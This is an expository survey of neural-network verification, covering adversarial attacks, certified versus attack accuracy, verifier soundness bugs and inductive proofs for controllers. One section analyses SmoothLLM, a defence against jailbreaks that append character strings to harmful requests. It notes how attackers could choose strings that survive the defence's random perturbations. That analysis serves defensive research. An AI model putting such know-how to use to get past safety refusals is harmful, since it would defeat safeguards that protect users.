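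Smaller boxes are easier to verify, but they contain fewer unseen sentences. *NLP Verification* (2024) calls the mismatch between sentences and geometric regions the embedding gap. To measure its effect, the paper proposes generating new variations of sentences already inside the verified regions and testing whether the regions cover those too. The percentage covered is an estimate from a sample of variations, not a proof about all paraphrases. The paper also examines whether regions built around sentences with similar meanings do better because of the meaning or because they have a suitable volume. Comparisons need to account for volume, since a larger box will usually contain more new sentences whatever its shape.

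## Guarantees relative to an attack

An attack that finds a counterexample refutes the property, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the property holds. Researchers still report failed attacks as evidence of robustness, mainly because attacks can run on networks far too large for a complete verifier. The strength of this evidence depends on how close the attacks come to the true worst case and whether anyone has tried an attack suited to the particular network.

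### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used both to test and to train networks in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. PGD uses the gradient of the loss, which measures how quickly the network's error would rise or fall if each input coordinate changed slightly. For a maximum-norm ball, the attack works as follows.

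1. Pick a random starting point x in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x.
3. Move every coordinate by a fixed step s in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a coordinate has left the ball or the valid range of pixel values, move it back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Run the network on the new x. If it misclassifies x, return x as a counterexample.
6. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times, then start again from a new random point.

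As a formula, with Π for the correction in step 4 and L for the loss, each update is

x ← Π( x + s · sign(∇L(x)) ).

An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε from the original example. It needs very little computation, but *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that it underestimates how vulnerable a network is. On one of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

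When PGD fails to find an adversarial example, the lowest margin it found is only an upper bound on the true minimum. If that margin is 0.5, the true minimum is at most 0.5 and could still be negative.

An attack can fail completely on the toy network. The margin is flat outside the spike between 0.32 and 0.34, so the gradient there is zero and PGD never moves. A run that starts inside the spike reaches a misclassified input within two steps of 0.01. But the spike covers only 2% of the range from 0 to 1, so each random start misses it with probability 0.98, and 100 starts all miss it with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Getting the chance of failure below 1% takes 228 starts. If the steps are 0.1 instead, every run that starts in the spike leaves it on the first step, so the attack succeeds only if it also tests its starting points.

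These probabilities depend on the width of the spike, which nobody testing a real network would know. They also get much worse with more inputs. A fault that covers 2% of the range in each of ten coordinates fills about 10⁻¹⁷ of the region, so random restarts would almost never land in it.

### Certified, true and attack accuracy

An image counts towards a network's certified accuracy if the network classifies it correctly and a verifier proves the property around it. It counts towards attack accuracy if the network classifies it correctly and the attack fails. No attack can succeed where a sound proof holds, so

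certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy.

A stronger attack can only lower the upper limit. The table shows this for a single MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues attacked with ε = 0.3.

| Attack | Steps | Runs per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
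| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The network is the same in every row, and its true robust accuracy is at most 89.3%. Part of the improvement from 40 to 100 steps may be because 40 steps were too few to cross the ball from one side to the other. Each step was 0.01 long, so 40 steps cover a distance of at most 0.4, but the ball is up to 0.6 wide.

Distances follow the same ordering. The radius that a verifier can prove is at most the distance to the nearest counterexample, which is at most the distance at which an attack finds one. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, Salman and colleagues found that PGD's distance was 1.5 to 5 times the proved radius. The distance to the nearest counterexample lies between the two, so the gap could come from loose bounds, a weak attack or both.

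Most published attack accuracies for image classifiers now come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, some of which use the network's gradients and others only its outputs. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, provides a public ranking based on it. In their list of downloadable CIFAR-10 models, whose newest entries date from 2024, the leading network classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and has an attack accuracy of 73.71% at ε = 8/255. An ordinarily trained network in the same list has 94.78% standard accuracy and 0.00% attack accuracy. Attack accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the ordinary network's true robust accuracy must be zero, while the leading network's could be anywhere from zero to 73.71%.

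That 73.71% and the best certified accuracy in Kaulen's results at the same ε, 35.49%, describe different networks, so the difference between them does not measure the gap between proofs and attacks. The true robust accuracy of Kaulen's network is at most 36.83%, so no better verifier could bring its certified accuracy near 73.71%. The ordering applies only to figures for the same network, test images and input region.

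The choice of images can reverse a comparison. In a demonstration, Croce and colleagues test a 2019 network on 50 images. Its accuracy falls from 92% to 58% under plain PGD, then to 54% and 52% as they add two stronger attacks. The same network scores higher in the ranking, at 59.53%, even though the ranking uses the full set of attacks, because the images are different.

A high attack accuracy does not guarantee high accuracy under other kinds of change, either. On 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog, the 2019 network classified 31.1% correctly and the ordinary network 74.4%.

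### How close attacks come to the worst case

Mądry and colleagues made the best-known case for relying on PGD. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, but with nearly the same loss and no outliers. They conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss, would find points with much higher loss than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD would withstand all first-order attacks.

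They compare this to cryptography, where a system needs to be secure only against attackers with limited computing power, but their evidence for this kind of guarantee is a pattern observed in some networks. They also acknowledge that their experiments do not rule out isolated points with much higher loss. The toy network has such points. 13% of the time, all 100 starts miss the spike. Every run then ends with a margin of exactly 0.5, and the results look even more uniform than theirs.

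Some later papers state the conclusion more strongly. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits Mądry and colleagues with arguing that PGD can find the worst perturbation in the allowed region. But their conjecture compares PGD only with other first-order attacks.

The distinction also affects adversarial training, which trains the network on the misleading inputs an attack finds. If the worst loss in the ball around an example were small enough, no attack could succeed there. But Mądry and colleagues' training program computes the loss only at the point PGD reaches, and the worst loss in the ball may be higher.

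To measure how much larger the changes found by attacks are than the smallest that would work, researchers need networks small enough to verify exactly. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used an MNIST classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. For each of ten images, they looked for the smallest change that would produce each of the nine wrong labels. An iterative attack by Carlini and Wagner found an initial adversarial example, and the exact verifier Reluplex then searched for closer ones until it had determined the minimum distance to within 0.001.

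In the maximum norm, the distances found by the attack were on average within about 12% of the true minimum, both for an ordinary network and for an adversarially trained one. On the adversarially trained network, the attack's average distance was 0.211 and the average true minimum was 0.193. For an image with those two distances, the attack would fail at any radius in between, and the image would wrongly count as robust. The averages cover only the searches that Reluplex finished, which were 81 of 90 on the adversarially trained network and 38 of 90 on the ordinary one.

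Some errors were much larger than the average. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's answer, because the attack had stopped at a local minimum. Starting with a random step did not help much, but starting with a small step towards the true minimum did. When the attack did badly on an image for one wrong label, it often did badly for the others too. For one image of a 9, the true minima were 21% to 47% lower than the attack's answers. Repeated attacks are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests would be, because they may all fail for the same reason.

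The same experiment strongly supported adversarial training. On the 35 problems that Reluplex finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Measured with the attack alone, the factor would have been 4.3. Carlini and colleagues point out that this improvement holds against all future attacks because it comes from exact minima, though only for those images and small networks.

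*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) extended exact measurement to networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, the verifier found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved the rest robust, so the classifier's true robust accuracy was exactly 95.62%. For every architecture and robust training method tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the verifier found more counterexamples than a strong first-order attack did, so accuracy under the attack overstated robustness.

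### Broken defences and adaptive attacks

All these measurements concern ordinary ReLU networks, whose gradients are informative. Attacks have given much more misleading results on networks with added defences. In a revised version of their paper, Carlini and colleagues report that attacks had already broken more than half of the defences in papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, including seven broken by Anish Athalye and colleagues. Tjeng and colleagues attribute the failure of such defences to loss functions designed for a particular defence and to ways around obfuscated gradients (gradients that give an attack no useful direction).

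A rounding layer like the one in the previous section obfuscates gradients. A tiny change in the input usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can do no better than test random points. PGD fails in the same way whether the rounding has removed the network's faults, as in the toy network, or only hidden them. An attacker who knows about the layer can leave it out when computing gradients, or use a search that needs only the network's outputs.

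An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, with full knowledge of how it works. Researchers now treat adaptive attacks as the standard for evaluating a defence, but a weak adaptive attack can be as misleading as any other weak attack. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that many recent defences failed against better attacks, even though their designers had tested them with adaptive ones.

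RobustBench describes adaptive evaluations, which design a new attack for each network, as slow and impossible to standardise, so it limits the networks it accepts. A network must generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. According to Croce and colleagues, defences that break these rules, except for some that come with proofs, often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much real robustness.

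Fixed attacks are still useful as a common minimum test. *RobustBench* reports that, in a large study, AutoAttack found lower accuracies than almost all of the defence designers' original evaluations. But designers could also tailor defences to AutoAttack. RobustBench therefore invites adaptive attacks on the networks it lists, and aims to record the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved on each.

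### Counterexamples that strong attacks miss

SoundnessBench, Zhou and colleagues' test for bugs in verifiers, also shows that strong attacks can fail badly on undefended networks. Its 26 networks are small, with 10, 25 or 75 inputs, and include convolutional networks, fully connected networks and vision transformers. The data are random numbers with random labels. For each network, Zhou and colleagues took 20 examples and planted a counterexample near each of ten of them. Each planted input differs from its example by at least 98% of ε in every coordinate, so it lies close to a corner of the ball, which has about 34 million corners in 25 dimensions.

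Zhou and colleagues trained each network with two losses. One pushes the network to misclassify the planted inputs, but stops as soon as the wrong class leads by 0.01. The other is adversarial training on all 20 examples, with up to 150 PGD runs of up to 150 steps each. These aims conflict, and at first each new round of training undid the last. They solved this by training on the perturbations from the most recent 300 rounds together.

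Both techniques were necessary. Across four network settings, training with the 0.01 limit produced an average of between 5.8 and 10 hidden counterexamples out of ten, compared with at most 1.2 without it. The program produced none when it kept only the latest one or ten rounds of perturbations.

After training, the researchers attacked every planted example with AutoAttack and with 1,000 runs of PGD, each 5,000 steps long. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples, across 25 of the 26 networks. On those 206 examples, attack accuracy is 100% and true robust accuracy is zero, the largest possible gap.

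The misclassified pockets are tiny. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues measured, the average distance from a planted counterexample to a correctly classified input was 0.00026 in one (ε = 0.5) and 0.00073 in the other (ε = 0.2). They also used PGD to find these distances, so the true distances may be smaller. If a pocket were a box extending 0.00026 in every direction, it would fill about 10⁻⁸² of a 25-dimensional ball of radius 0.5.

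Zhou and colleagues then ran four verifiers on the 206 examples with a limit of 100 seconds each. They tried α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT with both activation splitting (splitting on units) and input splitting. The table covers every network for which a verifier returned a false "proved" verdict.

| Network | Planted | α,β-CROWN, activation splitting | α,β-CROWN, input splitting | NeuralSAT, activation splitting | NeuralSAT, input splitting | Marabou 2023 |
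|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5, 25 inputs | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, ε = 0.2, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

PyRAT (the fourth verifier) and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, though neither could handle the transformers. The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which assumed that average-pooling layers (layers that average small patches of an image) always move by one patch width at a time. Because both verifiers relied on this faulty code, their agreement on these networks was not independent confirmation. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers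 suspected a problem in how it used an external solver but did not find the exact cause.

The verifiers found some of the counterexamples that the attacks missed. With input splitting, α,β-CROWN refuted an average of 65% of the planted examples across the two sigmoid networks. Splitting probably helped by confining each search to a smaller region. The planted counterexamples are therefore hidden only from particular attacks, and Zhou and colleagues recommend retesting them whenever a stronger attack appears.

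Passing the benchmark is only weak evidence that a verifier is sound. To test how large a bug the benchmark could reveal, Zhou and colleagues made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT skip a random share of the subproblems that splitting creates. On four networks, neither verifier produced a false proof until it skipped at least 38% of them, so a verifier that skipped fewer could have passed despite having a serious bug.

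### An exact search within one linear piece

Some methods give exact answers after restricting where they search. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, by Bastani and colleagues, describes each layer of a network by a set of constraints. It proves that the network gives x the label ℓ if and only if some values of the neurons satisfy all the constraints. The theorem covers networks of weighted sums, ReLUs and max-pooling layers. The distance to the nearest counterexample is then the smallest ε for which the constraints for some wrong label have a solution in the ball of radius ε around the input.

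Finding that distance exactly is intractable, so Bastani and colleagues fix each ReLU in the state it has at the original input x₀. (Their printed rule swaps the outputs for the two states by mistake.) The network is linear wherever those states hold, so a linear program can find the nearest counterexample in that region. To save time, they search only for inputs that the network gives the label scoring second highest at x₀.

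If the program returns a distance d, no input closer than d in the same linear piece receives that second label. There may be nearer counterexamples in other pieces or with other labels, so d is an upper bound on the true distance, as with any attack. At x₀ = 0.6 in the toy network, the linear piece runs from 0.34 to 1 and contains no counterexample, so the program finds nothing, although the property fails at 0.335, which is 0.265 away.

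The method was a much stronger attack than its predecessor. On an MNIST network, with changes of up to 20 brightness levels out of 255, it found counterexamples for 7.15% of the test images. The optimisation attack from Szegedy and colleagues' original paper found them for 1.32%, and the fast gradient sign method for 0.01%.

Bastani and colleagues also showed that a network can adapt to the attack used in its training. They retrained the network twice on counterexamples from the older attack. The share of vulnerable images fell by a quarter when measured by that attack, from 1.32% to 0.99%, but barely changed when measured by the linear program, from 7.15% to 6.97%. Testing with the older attack alone would therefore have overstated the improvement. Retraining on the linear program's counterexamples instead reduced the share to 1.12% as measured by the older attack and 5.03% as measured by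 the linear program.

*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019) extends the search from one linear piece to its neighbours. At every stage, the algorithm gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest counterexample, and this bound rises until it is exact. Starting from 0.6 in the toy network, searching the first piece proves a distance of at least 0.26, and searching the next gives the exact distance, 0.265. If the search stops early, the latest lower bound is still a valid guarantee against every attack.

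### A certificate that depends on the attacker

A mathematical guarantee for a language model's defence may hold only for attacks of a certain kind, and attackers can change their methods. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied attacks that append a string of characters to a harmful request to make a model comply. They found that these strings usually stop working when a small share of their characters changes.

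Their defence makes N copies of each prompt and randomly changes some characters in every copy. It runs the model on all of them and takes a vote on whether the responses are harmful. It then returns one of the responses that agree with the majority. If each altered copy independently has probability p of producing a harmless response, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) pᵗ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

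where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and p = 0.8, this is 99.4%. But voting strengthens whichever outcome is more likely. If an attacker finds a string for which p is only 0.3, the defence succeeds just 15% of the time, half as often as a single altered copy would.

The guarantee therefore depends on p, which Robey and colleagues calculate using what they call a simplifying assumption, that the attack string is k-unstable. This means that the attack fails if and only if at least k of the string's characters differ from the original. Then p is the probability that the random changes alter at least k characters of the string, which follows from the lengths of the prompt and the string. The formal statement in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds that k can't exceed either the length of the string or the number of characters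 the defence changes.

Taken literally, the assumption is very strong, because it covers every string that differs from the attacker's string in at least k places, including completely different ones. If an attacker has two working strings of the same length for one request, and they differ in k or more places, neither is k-unstable. A weaker assumption is enough for the proof, which only concerns the random copies that the defence makes.

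In experiments, the defence cut the success rate of one appended-string attack on Vicuna from 98% to below 1%. It only halved the success rate of an attack that uses persuasive ordinary language on Vicuna and GPT-4. The certificate does not apply to that attack because it does not depend on a fragile string. Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on an approximation of their defence and found it no stronger than the non-adaptive version, but this result is also evidence about a single attack.

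Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Vicuna and Llama 2, two models from 2023 with seven billion parameters each. The success rate of attacks fell steadily as more characters changed, but it did not reach zero. For one attack on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

On this curve, the rate never falls below 1.3%, however many changes are made. The original assumption, which Kumarappan and Mehrotra call overly conservative, is too optimistic on this point because it treats every attack with k or more changes as certain to fail.

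The revised theorem assumes only that an altered copy with at least k changes in the attack string produces a harmful response with probability at most η (ε in the paper). Then p is at least (1 − η) times the probability of k or more changes in the string. Setting η to zero recovers the original condition. In the worked example, η is 5%, and the fitted curve falls to that level at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the defence changes 24 at random. At least six of the changes fall in the string about 98% of the time, so p is at least 0.93. With ten copies, the formula gives the defence a success probability above 99.99%.

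That figure may be too high, because the theorem requires the 5% limit to hold for the particular string an attacker uses, while the curve shows an average over many strings. If one string in 20 survived almost any change and the others never did, the average would still be 5%, but the vote would fail against the surviving strings nearly every time. The defence would then stop about 95% of the strings, not 99.99%. An attacker who could identify the surviving strings would use only those.

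The values of k and η are also specific to one attack on one model. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that the ordinary-language attack would need a larger k for the same η, and that their fitted curves may not hold for other attacks or models. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee against a new attack without new measurements.

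## Proof by induction over layers and time steps

Mathematical induction proves a statement for every item in a sequence by showing that it holds for the first item and that, if it holds for one item, it holds for the next. In network verification, the items can be the layers of a network or the time steps of a system that runs a network repeatedly.

An inductive proof can give as strong a guarantee as a direct one, but only if every step is proved. If a faulty verifier wrongly accepts one step, or a step is checked only on samples, the conclusion is unproved.

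Albarghouthi traces this style of proof to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing. To prove that a short program computes factorials, Turing proved a lemma for each instruction and then combined the lemmas. Proofs about neural networks similarly combine a lemma for each layer.

### From one layer to the next

Let S₀ be the input region, and for each layer k let Sₖ be a set that should contain every value the layer can produce. Each inductive step must prove that if the values of layer k lie in Sₖ, those of layer k + 1 lie in Sₖ₊₁. If every step holds and the margin is positive throughout the last set, the network has the property on the whole region.

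A network has a fixed number of layers, so induction over them is strictly a finite chain of implications. Interval propagation is an argument of this kind in which every Sₖ is a box, so it belongs to both the direct and inductive categories. DLV also works through the layers in order, but it tests finitely many points in each, so its steps are proofs only under the extra conditions described earlier.

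Errors accumulate along the chain because each step has to treat the extra points in the previous set as real and then adds more.

Suppose one layer turns a pair of values (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), and the next turns (p, q) into ((p + q)/2, (p − q)/2). Suppose also that added constants, omitted here, keep every ReLU switched on. The second layer then undoes the first, so if a and b start between −1 and 1, they also end in that range.

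Both outputs of the first layer range over [−2, 2], so a box around them includes the pair (2, 2), which would require a = 2. The second layer's box is therefore also [−2, 2] in each coordinate, twice the true width. Each further pair of layers doubles the width, so after ten pairs the box is 1,024 times the true width. Zonotopes would be exact here because the layers are linear.

### Cutting a network into parts

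Engineers use a similar argument, called assume-guarantee reasoning, for systems that are too large to verify whole. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) gives the simplest rule for two components. One proof shows that the first component has the desired property under some assumption about the second, and another shows that the second meets that assumption. According to the paper, the main challenge is finding suitable assumptions.

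The rule is simpler for a network because its parts run one after another. If the first part maps every input in C into a set I, and the second part gives a positive margin everywhere in I, then the whole network has a positive margin on C.

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to save memory. On a 24-gigabyte graphics card, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT ran out of memory on one family of image classifiers beyond nine residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them). The paper's tool, CoVeNN, cuts the network into parts and passes them one at a time to one of these verifiers.

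1. Cut the network into parts that the underlying verifier can handle.
2. Compute a box that contains all the outputs of the first part, use it as the input region of the second part, and continue in this way.
3. Try to prove the property for the last part. If that succeeds, report "proved".
4. Otherwise, search for the extreme outputs of each earlier part by following gradients. This gives a smaller box, which may leave out some real outputs.
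5. Choose a box between the two and ask the verifier to prove that it contains every output. If the verifier cannot, use the tightest limits it did prove.
6. Return to step 3 with the new boxes, and give up after a set number of rounds.

In the paper's small example, the first part has two outputs. The initial box gives them the ranges [−5, 5] and [−10, 10], which are too loose to prove the property. The search finds outputs only within [−2, 2] and [−4, 4], so CoVeNN tries [−3, 3] and [−5, 5]. The verifier fails to prove these limits but proves [−4, 4] and [−7, 7], which are tight enough for the second part. CoVeNN uses the search to choose which boxes to try, but the proof uses only boxes that the verifier has proved.

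Duong and colleagues tested the method on seven networks with 20 robustness properties each and a limit of one hour per property. Three of the networks were autoencoders, which reproduce their input, and four were image classifiers. The table gives the number of properties proved with NeuralSAT as the underlying verifier.

| Network | Layers | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN without steps 4–6 | Full CoVeNN |
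|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, base | 20 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| ResNet6 | 20 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet12 | 38 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet18 | 56 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| ResNet36 | 110 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Total, out of 140 | | 14 | 45 | 95 |

α,β-CROWN alone proved 11 properties, and CoVeNN raised that to 59. Duong and colleagues attribute much of the difference between 59 and 95 to α,β-CROWN's weaker support for a type of layer in the autoencoders.

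On ResNet6 the method made no cuts and gained nothing. On the larger classifiers the gain came from fitting the problem into memory, so a card with more memory might reduce that gain. Tightening the boxes mattered most for the autoencoders. In the base autoencoder, tightening improved the limits of 91% of the neurons at the cuts and narrowed their ranges by 31%.

CoVeNN cut the deepest network, which has 110 layers and about a million neurons, into three parts. The network has only 706,000 parameters, far fewer than the competition's VGG-16. CoVeNN reports only "proved" or "unknown", because a failure inside an intermediate box may involve values that no input produces. In the study, 42 of the 140 properties were not settled by any tool.

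### Networks that run in a loop

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries some of its values over to the next item. A neural controller forms a similar loop with its surroundings. It takes the state of a system, such as a car's position and speed, as input and outputs an action that helps determine the next state.

One way to verify a loop is to unroll it into an ordinary network without loops, by making one copy of the network per step and connecting the copies in a line. Albarghouthi points out that the length of the input determines how many copies a recurrent network needs, so a sentence of n words takes n copies. A controller, however, often runs for an unknown number of steps. A proof for 100 copies covers only the first 100 steps, and each additional copy makes verification harder.

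An invariant is a set of states that contains the starting states, includes only safe states and is closed, meaning that no single step leaves it. Together, these conditions guarantee that the system is safe at every step. Each check involves at most one step, so the effort does not depend on how long the system runs.

Consider a system whose state is a single number x, which a one-unit network updates by the rule

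next x = 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5).

The system starts in [0, 0.4] and is safe as long as x ≤ 1.2. Every starting state goes to 0 and stays there, so the system is always safe. Yet induction on "x ≤ 1.2" fails, because a step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. For example, the state after 1.2 is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4.

The stronger statement "x ≤ 1" can be proved by induction. The starting states satisfy it, and if x is at most 1, the next state is at most 2 × 0.5 = 1. So x always stays below 1.2, and the system is always safe.

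The set of states up to c is an invariant for any c from 0.4 to 1. A lower value leaves out some starting states, and a value between 1 and 1.2 fails because 2c − 1 is then greater than c.

### Why looking back further does not help

Hardware and software verifiers often use an extension of induction called k-induction. The base case is that the first k states of every run are safe, and the inductive step is that any k consecutive safe states are followed by another safe state. Ordinary induction is the case k = 1. A larger k makes the step easier to prove because the step then assumes more safe states.

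In the example, k-induction on "x ≤ 1.2" fails for every k. A state 1 + d, with d positive, goes to 1 + 2d, then to 1 + 4d, and so on. Its distance from 1 doubles at each step, so a state close enough to 1 stays safe for as long as one likes and then leaves. For k = 5 a sequence that breaks the step is

1.0125, 1.025, 1.05, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4.

The first five states are safe and the sixth is not. For any other k, starting at 1 + 0.2/2ᵏ⁻¹ gives k safe states followed by 1.4. The system never reaches these states from its real starting points, but the induction step has to hold for all sequences of safe states, reachable or not. The invariant x ≤ 1 excludes these states.

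This argument relies on real numbers, which can lie arbitrarily close to 1. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, the next number above 1 is about 1 + 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and a run starting there has 50 safe states before reaching an unsafe one. k-induction would therefore succeed at k = 51, using 51 linked states instead of the single step that x ≤ 1 needs.

### Finding invariants for recurrent networks

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) replaces unrolling with a single copy of the network. Each stored value becomes an ordinary input, and one more input, t, gives the time step. An invariant bounds the stored values in terms of t. Any verifier for loop-free networks can check both the invariant and the final property.

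The paper's running example has one stored value m, which starts at 0. At each step the network outputs max(0, m + input) and stores the result as the new m. Inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the question is whether the output can reach 16 within five steps.

The proof uses the invariant m ≤ 3(t − 1). In the base case, t = 1, both sides are zero. If this limit holds at time t, the output is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is the limit on m at time t + 1. At the fifth step m is at most 12, so the output is at most 15 and cannot reach 16.

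This invariant's bound grows with time, so unlike x ≤ 1, it doesn't prove the property for every time step. With six steps and every input equal to 3, the output would reach 18. The advantage over unrolling is that the verifier's network stays the same size however many steps the property covers.

To find invariants automatically, Jacoby and colleagues restrict the search to limits of the form m ≤ α(t − 1) and look for α by binary search. If the induction step fails, α is too small and the search raises it. If the step succeeds but the limit is too loose to prove the property, the search lowers it. In the example, the step requires α to be at least 3, and the property requires it to be below 3.25.

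When a layer stores several values, raising the limit on one can break the proof of the limit on another. The tool therefore uses mixed-integer programming to choose the limits together.

On a small speaker-recognition network, the tool settled a query of 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while a tool that unrolls the network had not finished after 24 hours. Jacoby and colleagues also tested six larger networks, of about 220 neurons each, on 2,850 queries of 2 to 20 steps. The tool proved 1,919 of these (67%). The other 931 were inconclusive, meaning that the network might have a counterexample or the proof might need a different form of invariant.

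Those 1,919 proofs establish less than full robustness. Each network chooses among 20 speakers, but each query checks only whether the second-ranked speaker can overtake the first. The other 18 could in principle overtake the first too. The test inputs were also artificial, since before perturbation each repeats the same 40 numbers at every time step.

The tool proved fewer queries as the sequences grew longer. Its bounds on the values in the networks widen with every step, while the values themselves usually do not grow much.

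### Safety certificates for controllers

For a controller, the invariant is often the set where some function V of the state is zero or negative. Engineers call such a function a safety certificate, and it can itself be a neural network. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, state two conditions for it. Let X be the state space, let F(x) be the state that follows x under the controller, and let g(x) ≤ 0 mean that x is safe. Then for every x in X:

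if V(x) ≤ 0, then g(x) ≤ 0;

if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(F(x)) ≤ 0.

The first condition requires every certified state to be safe, and the second requires the certified set to be closed. In the one-number example, V(x) = x − 1 and g(x) = x − 1.2 satisfy both.

Several kinds of certificate lead to conditions like these. The value function in Yang and colleagues' title gives the worst value g will take at any future time. A barrier function limits how fast the system can approach the edge of the certified set, so the system cannot cross it. A Lyapunov function decreases along every run until the system reaches its target, which proves that the system both stays safe and settles there. In the example, x itself decreases at every step while it is between 0 and 1. A run from 0.9 goes to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then 0.

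A network trained on sampled states rarely satisfies both conditions everywhere. Yang and colleagues therefore alternate training with a search for counterexamples. A gradient-based attack finds most of them in batches. When it stops finding any, a mixed-integer solver either proves both conditions or returns another counterexample for further training.

Training on counterexamples tends to shrink the certified set, and in some experiments by Yang and colleagues the set became empty. An empty set satisfies both conditions, because no state has V(x) ≤ 0. A proof of the conditions is therefore useful only for starting states inside the set, and whether a state is inside needs a separate check. To counter the shrinkage, Yang and colleagues add a term to the training loss that favours including safe states from which the system enters the set in one step.

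Researchers call this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. "Inductive" here means learning from examples, but the method also uses proof by induction. Training generalises from examples to propose a certificate, which a verifier must then prove. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) uses the same loop but doesn't require the learned function to be exact. It proves a bound on how far the function is from satisfying the equations that define the true one, and uses this bound to derive sound inner and outer estimates of the states from which the system can reach a given target.

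### Certificates in the 2026 competition

Yang and colleagues' cersyve benchmark covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each task comes with a certificate after initial training and another after fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues consider the problem in some sense harder than image robustness because both conditions must hold over the whole bounded state space. However, the networks are much smaller, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters in the competition.

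Ladner and colleagues report results for 12 of these certificates. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT settled all 12, proving six and refuting six. PyRAT and CORA each missed one proof. SuperSimple, which computes bounds without splitting, also refuted six but proved none.

A second benchmark, lsnc_relu, tests a Lyapunov function for a neural controller that flies a simulated quadrotor in two dimensions. Its network has six inputs and only 275 parameters, but the tools' results differed far more than on the first benchmark. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 instances, proving 68 and refuting 12, and no other tool proved any.

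Each of the 80 instances covers a randomly chosen ring of states in which the Lyapunov function lies between two values. Proofs for separate rings establish stability only if the rings together cover the whole region of interest.

### Proofs for a fixed length of time

Another competition examines complete control systems over limited periods. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its 2026 round, which used four tools on 12 benchmarks. The organisers do not rank the tools.

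The tools start from a set of possible states and repeatedly compute a set that contains every state the system can reach by the next control step. This has the same form as induction over layers, with one set for each time step, and the sets grow looser in the same way. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines linear bounds on the controller with polynomial approximations of the system's motion, including limits on their error.

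In one benchmark, a neural network controls a car that follows another at a safe distance. The car in front suddenly brakes, and a verification tool has to prove that the distance stays safe for five seconds. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds, so the proof covers 50 decisions and nothing afterwards. If the tool showed that the reachable set returns inside an earlier certified set, it would have found an invariant and could prove safety for all time.

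Some properties are better suited to proofs over a limited period than to invariants. For example, one benchmark requires a vehicle to reach a small target area within ten seconds. An invariant alone can prove only that the vehicle stays within some set, not that it reaches the target.

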